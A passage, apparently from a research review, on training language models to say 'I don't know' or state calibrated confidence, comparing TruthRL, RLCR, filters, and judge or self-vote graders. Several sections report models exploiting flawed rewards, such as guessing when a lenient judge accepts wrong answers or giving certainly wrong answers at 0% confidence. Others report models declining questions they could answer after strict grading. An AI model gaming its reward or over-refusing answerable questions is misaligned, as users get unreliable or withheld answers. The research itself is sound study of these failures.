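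Pan and colleagues tried to adapt the reward to each question instead. Their method, TIAR, estimates the model's success rate $\hat p$ from the sampled attempts that gave an answer, and adds $1-2\hat p$ to the learning signal for abstaining. This encourages abstention on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. But the adjustment is positive only when $\hat p$ is below 0.5, which is when TruthRL already reinforces abstention. TIAR therefore changes how strongly the model learns to abstain, but not the threshold. This may be why the gains were modest. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets, in a single training run.

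### Whether the skill carries over

Training a model to decline can teach it a habit of declining particular kinds of question. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that rewarding refusals or expressions of doubt can make a model overfit to abstaining without making its reasoning more reliable.

The broadest test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets. It includes questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, call for a subjective opinion or depend on outdated facts. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found that making models larger helped little. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where developers had trained the models to reason.

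The usual reward for reasoning training probably explains much of this because, like an accuracy test, it gives no credit for declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. For these models, at least, the difficulty is more in abstaining than in recognizing when to abstain, which should make abstention easier to train.

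More recent models have not clearly solved the problem. Pan and colleagues compared three proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, with an 8-billion-parameter model trained with TIAR. On questions with unknown answers, the small model beat all three on the share of its abstentions that were warranted and on a combined score that also counts how many unanswerable questions it declined. But the comparison favours the small model. A single 8-billion-parameter Llama model graded its responses in both training and the final test, so it may have learned that grader's quirks. The grader's verdicts match human ones only 82.3% of the time.

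A model can do well on AbstentionBench without knowing its own limits, because many of the questions are ones nobody could answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a model in the narrower skill of recognising such questions. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing, as checked by a small language model. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. A model that recognises a question as answerable therefore scores higher by guessing than by saying "I don't know", even if it has no idea of the answer.

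The 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Explaining what is missing is also far more useful than a bare refusal. But most uncheckable questions are well formed. A forecasting question may not be missing any information the user could supply, and a model trained this way would have learned to answer it.

When a model is trained to recognise its own ignorance, transfer seems to depend on how similar the new questions are to the training questions. Reinforced Hesitation carried over from MedMCQA to MedQA, another set of medical exam questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained a separate model to judge answers to TriviaQA questions, then tested it on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. On NQ-Open, the system performed better than one using the original model's confidence, but worse than one that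 always abstained. These two sets are much more alike than trivia and a legal dispute.

### Training compared with filtering

Instead of training the model to say "I don't know", a developer could withhold its least confident answers. The fairest way to compare the two approaches is to set the confidence cutoff so that both answer the same share of questions, and then count the errors. Zhang and colleagues did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, and also worked out where the difference in errors came from.

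Let $e_0$ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and let $c$ be coverage after abstention. The error rate among the remaining answers is

$$e=\frac{e_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered.

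Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 20 answers, 15 of which are wrong. That leaves 25 errors in 80 answers, an error rate of 31.25%. If training also corrected a net 4 of those 80 answers, $G_{\text{ans}}$ would be 0.05 and the error rate would fall to 26.25%.

TruthRL beat a filter on the original model by giving better answers, but it was no better at choosing which questions to decline. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. For a simpler filter, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, the figure was 59.5%.

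This suggested training a model only to answer accurately and adding a filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The table shows the average percentage of answers that were wrong, with the filters adjusted to match each trained method's coverage. UCPO, another reinforcement learning method, changes the rewards during training.

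| Method for training abstention | Trained to abstain | Original model plus probe | Accuracy-trained model plus probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than even a filter on the original model, so there is little reason to use them for questions like these. The case against TruthRL is weaker. The accuracy-trained model with a probe beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different credits for abstaining, and its average lead across all 27 was 1.5 percentage points. That lead came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. TruthRL was slightly ahead on average for the other two models.

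The filter's clearest advantage is that a developer can control it by changing its threshold, without retraining. TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even with retraining. When Zhang and colleagues used credits of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which should have set thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Jha and colleagues saw far larger changes, perhaps because their models could pick "I don't know" from a list.

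Filtering has limits too, because it relies on right and wrong answers having different levels of confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that models had given an average confidence of at least 95%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 73.8% of these answers were right. Withholding the least confident fifth raised that to 79.3%, and no filter in the test raised accuracy by more than 5.5 percentage points when withholding that share. The paper's explanation is that training models to follow instructions makes their right and wrong answers look almost equally certain.

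A checker that uses more than a single confidence score may do better. The checker in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* was trained on 8,000 candidate answers, each marked right or wrong. It raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Reinforcement learning in the same study produced no consistent gains, although each run used only 504 questions, while the checker used 2,000. Checkers and probes are both trained on marked answers, so filtering with them requires an answer key as much as training the model does.

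### Whether models have a single "abstain" direction

People say "I can't answer that" when they don't know the answer, when a question is unclear and when a request is dangerous. If models process these cases in the same way, training one kind of abstention could change the others. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for a shared mechanism, mainly in Qwen3-4B.

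They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether there was a reason to decline. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, and specifying the 2006 film removes the ambiguity. To test ignorance, they swapped a real novel for an invented one, and to test safety, they swapped a harmless request for a harmful one. For each reason, they averaged the model's internal activations over 64 prompts of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they could add or subtract while the model was running.

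The three directions overlapped slightly. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.19 between ignorance and safety, 0.16 between ignorance and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. Two random directions in a model of this size would typically have a similarity only about 0.02 away from zero, so the overlap is probably real, but most of each direction is separate.

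Even this small overlap affected behaviour. The model expressed doubt when asked who played a fictional character in the film *When We First Met*, but it invented an actress after the researchers subtracted the safety direction. Changing the ignorance or safety direction affected all three kinds of abstention, while changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention due to ignorance but not abstention for safety. Adding a direction also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered, so it made the model more reluctant in general rather than improving its judgement.

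These experiments covered only two small models, and the grader recorded whether a response abstained, not whether it was correct. Itai and colleagues warn that trying to reduce excessive abstention could weaken safety refusals. The *Casino Royale* and invented-actress examples suggest that a developer who trains a model to refuse fewer harmless requests should also check whether it has started inventing more facts.

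## Training a model to state how sure it is

Hedging gives the user both an answer and a warning, so it is a middle course between answering plainly and declining. If the warning is an accurate probability, users can apply their own confidence threshold. One model could then serve both a student and a doctor, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues' built-in penalties would require two models.

Without special training, models are bad at stating how sure they are. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of language models, found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compared three ways for a model to express doubt when it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to give a number. Developers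 who want usable probabilities therefore have to train models to give them.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule grades stated probabilities so that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The most familiar is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Its penalty is $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

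Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

Stating 70% costs least. In general, if the chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. Squaring matters because a penalty equal to the distance between $q$ and $a$ would teach the model to exaggerate. If the model were right 70% of the time, its average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

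Good calibration alone can be nearly useless. A model that gets 70% of questions right and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the user learns nothing about which answers to doubt. Its average Brier penalty is 0.21, while a model that stated nearly 100% for its right answers and nearly 0% for its wrong ones would score close to zero. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

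### How RLCR works

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the Brier score into reinforcement learning. They call the method RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then an analysis of how uncertain it is, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1, each in its own labelled part of the response. A program compares the answer with an answer key and calculates the reward:

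$$R = a-(q-a)^2.$$

At 95% confidence, a right answer earns a reward of almost 1 and a wrong one about −0.9. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. The training algorithm is a version of GRPO, as in TruthRL.

Damani and colleagues prove that this reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. The reasoning is short. Subtracting the expected Brier penalty from the expected score for correctness, $p$, leaves

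$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Whatever answer the model gives, its average reward is highest when $q=p$. That average is then $p^2$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a test in which accuracy fell from 9% to zero under that reward.

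Some other proper scoring rules would not work even with the correctness term. The logarithmic score, for instance, gives a penalty of $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence, so the penalty for confident errors has no limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would get an average reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would get a higher reward of 0.

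The proof describes the best possible policy, but training may not find it. To see how close training comes, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

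The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten confidence bands. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers. The classifier is a second model that learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
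|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Its calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have no calibration error. That model's Brier penalty would be about 0.235. RLCR's was 0.21, so its confidence was only moderately informative about individual answers. Its discrimination was 0.69, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training, so the ordinary model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

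On the other datasets, RLCR's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. MIT's announcement of the work, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, advertises a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%. RLCR achieved that on HotpotQA, but on unfamiliar tasks it cut the error by about half. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that error on such tasks is often high, and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

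RLCR's advantage over a separate classifier was also smaller in mathematics. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems, RLCR and the classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10 on similar problems, but the classifier had better discrimination (0.78 against 0.67). A short round of fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR closed that gap but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

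Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from having the model analyze its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its HotpotQA calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Deriving abstention from confidence

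Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), mostly at ByteDance, arrived at the same reward from the opposite starting point in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a model that would abstain whenever its chance of being right was below a threshold $t$ chosen by the user. They first put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. The model largely ignored the threshold and declined to answer too often even when it was zero.

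Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence $q$ and withheld the answer if $q<t$. For a given threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Nobody knows in advance which threshold a user will want, so they averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer then earns $2q-q^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$, the same rewards as in RLCR.

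Under the Brier reward, a model that states 70% confidence is in effect answering everyone whose threshold is below 70% and declining to answer everyone else. If it overstates its confidence, it answers some people it should have declined to answer, and understating it causes the opposite error. A developer can give some thresholds more weight than others. Wu and colleagues tried a version that emphasised thresholds near 0 and 1, which punishes confident errors more severely.

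A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The version trained with the Brier reward had a discrimination of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.71 for GPT-5, which was not trained this way. GPT-5 was much more accurate, solving 68% of the problems against 39.5%. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the small model chose correctly between answering and abstaining 78.2% of the time. Always abstaining would have been right 60.5% of the time, so using the model's confidence improved on that by nearly 18 percentage points. Using GPT-5's confidence improved on always answering by only about 4 points.

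The skill carried over only partly to SimpleQA's factual questions. Discrimination rose from 0.56 to 0.70, but the model got just 5.8% of the questions right and its calibration error was 0.46. This implies that its stated confidence averaged around 50%, so most users would still have been badly misled. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration as on par with frontier models including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its error was close to Gemini's 0.45, but Grok's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10.

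Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although the answer key covered only the final result. Multiplying the confidences worked poorly for judging steps. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall confidence of 11%, which may be about right for the solution even if the confidence in every step is too high. Using the lowest confidence as the overall figure encourages the model to identify its weakest step. This raised discrimination between good and bad steps, as graded by GPT-5, from 0.62 to 0.79. The method also needs much less marking than HALT.

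Both methods need something outside the model to turn the confidence into a decision. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training models to follow a threshold in the prompt directly, the approach that failed for Wu and colleagues. That would suit an agent working without supervision. When a person makes the final decision, a stated confidence is more useful, because they can also see how far it is from their threshold.

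### From internal confidence to words

Most users see phrases such as "I think" or "it's likely" rather than a probability, and these phrases can convey more or less confidence than the model's internal calculations suggest.

Even a model's stated confidence may measure something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that do not reason before answering, the probabilities assigned to the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68, but it was usually better than those probabilities at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer.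 Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. These models had no RLCR-style training, which aims to tie stated confidence to correctness.

Expressing confidence in words distorts it further. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, so in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) judged each of 13 models by its own usage. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses and checking how many contradicted it. They then averaged the confidence estimates for each phrase.

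A phrase's average confidence on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence fairly well on similar questions, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. On different kinds of questions, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For models like Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. Much of the apparent consistency in how the models ranked their phrases came from including sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

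Readers, however, respond to the exact phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when it opened with different phrases: 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Few writers would intend such a large difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", and a model may choose between them for reasons unrelated to its confidence. *When Probably Isn't Enough*, a USC Information Sciences Institute account of research on 17 common probability phrases, also describes a mismatch between the numbers that models and people attach to the same words.

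### What "I'm not sure, but..." does to readers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how such wording affects decisions. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For two of these groups, half of the responses began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI and how often they were right.

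| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. The impersonal ones had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People without the AI did slightly better than any other group, probably because nearly all of them searched the web.

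The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people were right about as often on unhedged responses (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), both well above the 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. The hedges therefore seem to have made people warier of the whole system. That was useful because the system was wrong half the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same wariness might well have lowered accuracy.

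However, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, giving an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without hedges. This may not always happen. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied similar cues in an online experiment and a field study and reported positive effects on user experience.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's ordinary explanation and judge how likely its answer was to be right. People's discrimination, or how well their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones, was only about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The researchers then produced explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and analysed the cases where the wording matched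 the internal probability. People became better at judging which answers to trust, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that they had no better source to rely on. They mostly lacked expertise, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could search the web. A hedge is therefore most useful when it prompts someone to check, but with many uncheckable questions, users can't. Some users can still check what a grader could not, such as a tenant who has the lease in front of them. Others can delay a decision or choose an option that is easier to reverse.

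The usefulness of a model's hedges depends heavily on how well they track its errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of an AI choosing puzzle pieces from a partner's description. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and placed hedges only on wrong moves, people accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones. Placing hedges that way requires already knowing which moves are wrong. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying errors, people deferred to them without making better decisions.

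Presentation can also weaken a warning or even reverse its effect. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, people rated responses as confident even when the wording was tentative, as in "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people trust an answer more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so several fluent paragraphs could undo a brief hedge at the start. Wu and colleagues propose highlighting the doubtful parts of a response, but in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because they took the unmarked words as verified.

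### Vague and testable hedges

A model could add "It may depend" to every response, and no outcome could show the phrase to be wrong. The phrase also gives a training program nothing to score, except perhaps how highly a reward model rates it.

Stated probabilities can be checked once the answers are known. A single outcome gives a 70% forecast a Brier penalty but doesn't refute it. Many forecasts together can provide strong evidence that the probabilities are wrong. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 unrelated forecasts at 70%, usually between 60 and 80 of them will be correct. If only 40 are correct, the model was overconfident.

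Words can be almost as testable as numbers if everyone knows what they mean. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* defined ten phrases, with "Likely" covering 60% to 70% and "Almost certain" 90% to 100%. Users would need to see the same definitions, or they would have to guess what "likely" means.

A hedge without a number can also be tested if it names what the answer depends on. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of leading chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A caveat such as "This applies only in England" tells readers in Scotland that they need a different answer, and anyone can check whether it is true. Adding "rules may vary" would have been safe but not very helpful.

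Probabilities lose this advantage when the correct answer will never be known, for example when experts disagree about what a research paper implies. A survey could test a prediction that 70% of specialists would accept one interpretation, but the model would again be predicting approval.

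## Training abstention without an answer key

R-Tuning needs an answer key to decide which questions to label "I don't know", and TruthRL and RLCR need one to calculate rewards. Even a probe that filters out doubtful answers learns from answers already marked right or wrong. When a question's answer can't be checked, the training signal has to come from another source.

### The missing label

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. A program can award the half point without any information about the subject. But it can't determine whether the model should have abstained, because that depends on whether the answer the model withheld would have been right.

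Suppose two models face the same 100 uncheckable questions and decline the same 40. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer none and an abstention half a point. If they had to answer those 40, the first model would get 8 right and the second 36. Abstaining earns each of them 20 points, which is more than the first would get by answering but less than the second would. With an answer key, a researcher could find this out by blocking "I don't know" and grading the answers the models gave instead. Without a key, the researcher has only the 40 abstentions, which are word for word the same for both models, so any reward calculated from them is the same too. Changing the credit for abstaining would push both models in the same direction, toward declining more if it is raised and guessing more if it is lowered.

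*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves something similar in an idealised setting. A detector that learns only from examples of correct statements faces a problem as hard as identifying a language from sample sentences, which is impossible for many collections of languages. If the examples also include incorrect statements labelled as such, detection is always possible. The theorem concerns detectors that eventually make no mistakes, so it does not rule out substitutes that are right most of the time.

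Without an answer key, developers could have a judge grade the model's answers, reward the model for agreeing with itself, or train it on questions that do have a key and hope it learns to abstain on others too. Researchers test these substitutes by hiding the key to an ordinary question set during training, then using it to count the model's mistakes. Mistakes can't be measured without a key, so the test questions can only approximate the ones nobody can check. Most uncheckable questions lack the short, settled answers of trivia, which both the model and the judge have probably seen many times.

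### A judge in place of the key

The most thorough test is in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026). Across 814 runs, the researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using the rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 described above. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, five open judges roughly the same size as the trained models, and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The smaller judges estimated the probability that an answer was right, and the answer earned the reward of 1 if that probability reached a threshold the researchers set.

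With the threshold at 0.5, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 80% of Llama's answers, including about half of the wrong ones. Guessing therefore earned high rewards, and Llama learned to answer nearly everything. To teach abstention, the researchers had to make the judge stricter. The table shows the effect on Llama for new questions from PopQA, which covers people, places and works. For these runs, the researchers picked the questions about the best-known subjects. The true reward is recalculated with the correct answers and scaled so that 100 means every answer was right. The last column covers separate questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and counts only capitals that Llama knew before training.

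| Grader | Declined | Wrong | True reward | Former-state capitals declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10% | 11% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 12% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 1% | 18% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 26% | 6% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% of answers | 61% | under 1% | 69.0 | 98% |

At the strictest setting, Llama stopped answering when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had answered correctly in all 32 attempts before training. It declined to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it could name before training, but only 1% of present-day ones. It could still produce most of the answers it withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had declined to give.

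The training data contained very little about former states. Seventeen of the 750 questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Some of these rejections had more to do with the strict threshold than with gaps in the judge's knowledge. For example, the judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict setting required about 0.98. The judge's probabilities determined which correct answers it rejected, but any grader, however accurate, that accepts only 35% of Llama's answers must reject at least 58% of the correct ones, because about 83% of the answers were correct before training.

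To test whether these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance used another strict judge's verdicts for the training questions and changed only those on the 12 capitals. When none of the 12 were rejected, Llama declined 31% of the test questions on former-state capitals. Four false rejections among the 750 training questions raised this to 85%, and rejecting all 12 raised it to 97%. Qwen declined 15%, 41% and 76% in the same three conditions.

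A judge's strictness also does damage on its own. When the researchers altered the answer key to reject right answers at random, until models trained with it abstained as often as those trained with the judge, Llama stopped giving half of the former-state capitals. The rest of the loss came from the pattern in the judge's rejections, which training exaggerated. Llama declined to give between 62% and 95% of even the former-state capitals that a strict judge would have accepted, depending on the judge.

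### Why the usual checks miss it

A developer who monitored accuracy and abstention would probably not notice the missing category, because the strict judges changed which questions the models declined but not how many. Per 100 new questions, models trained with these judges declined 25.5 that they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often after random rejections.

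A more lenient grader makes the problem harder to detect. Yue and Vance repeated the test with verdicts copied from the Qwen judge at the setting where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Accepting the 12 training capitals led Llama to decline 5% of the former-state capitals in the test, and rejecting them led it to decline 90%. But overall abstention on PopQA was 8% in the first case and 6% in the second, so the model that declined most of the former-state capitals looked slightly less cautious overall.

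Adding more judges did not help. A majority vote of the five small judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 capitals, and the models trained on that vote lost 85% of the category for Qwen and 95% for Llama. The judges came from different laboratories but made similar mistakes. On PopQA, when one strict judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too.

The effect extended beyond questions about former states. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", models trained with strict judges declined to answer 83% of those that Llama had answered confidently and correctly. Models trained with random rejections declined 42%, and models trained with the answer key declined 3%. It is unknown whether the same thing happens in longer responses. Yue and Vance looked for it in a set of open-ended requests, but the judges' false rejections did not cluster in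 particular categories, so they did not train any models on those requests.

One alternative is to keep the judge lenient and give more credit for abstaining. With a credit of 0.85, most of the former-state capitals remained, but the judge still rewarded wrong answers. The Qwen model declined 17% of questions and got 33% wrong, whereas with the same credit and an answer key it declined 38% and got 16% wrong.

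Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided both problems without seeing the reference answers. This is encouraging for questions that a stronger model can answer but the available human raters cannot. It is less relevant to questions at the limit of what the best models know, because no stronger judge is available. Lack of knowledge also did not fully explain the small judges' errors, since on another question set the Qwen judge could itself answer 67% to 81% of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer.

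Answer keys can also reject correct answers. On NQ-Open, the key accepted only answers that matched a short reference text, and it rejected more than a third of the answers that a closer audit counted as right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also found valid answers among those its exact-match key had rejected. In Yue and Vance's runs, these false rejections occurred on all kinds of questions, and the models became more cautious in general. Llama declined 70% of new questions and earned a lower true reward than before training. Four of six Qwen runs produced a model that answered "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those models were right on only 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model, so they had lost knowledge as well as willingness to answer.

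Developers can look for a judge's blind spots before training by running it on the answers that the untrained model gives almost every time and counting the rejections by type of question. In Yue and Vance's data, the strict judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% of all such answers. Although this method requires no answer key, it is informative only if the answers a model repeats are mostly right. About nine in ten were right in this data, but nobody can confirm that for questions whose answers cannot be checked.

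### Rewarding the model for agreeing with itself

Yue and Vance also tried a grader with no outside knowledge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The sampling took 24,000 short answers, fewer than the 30,720 verdicts a judge might have to give in a single run.

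Across two models and three question sets, the average true reward was only 0.2 points lower than with the real answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher. None of the 18 runs produced a model that declined every question. Llama lost 11% of the former-state capitals and Qwen lost 9%, far less than with a strict judge.

The result is less surprising given how little the models learned from better graders. When both declined the same number of questions, models trained with the answer key did slightly worse than an untrained model that answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. Training mostly taught the model to do in one attempt what it could already do with 32. Even training with graders that knew the answers corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than training on the model's own vote. Zhang and colleagues similarly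 found TruthRL no better than a filter at choosing which questions to decline. On new questions, the model has no grader and must rely on its own confidence and whatever it has learned about types of question.

The same reasoning explains why grading errors differ so much in their effects. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model tended to memorise that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A rule such as "decline questions about former states", however, applies to questions the model has never seen.

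### Confident, consistent errors

Agreement between samples is useful only if the samples tend to differ when the model is wrong. In one of the six combinations, Qwen on TriviaQA, they often agreed on a wrong answer. Only 47% of the answers shared by 20 to 25 of the 32 samples were right, so the vote rewarded answers that were more likely wrong than right. The trained model declined just 12% of new questions, got 28% wrong and scored 3.4 points below the model trained with the answer key.

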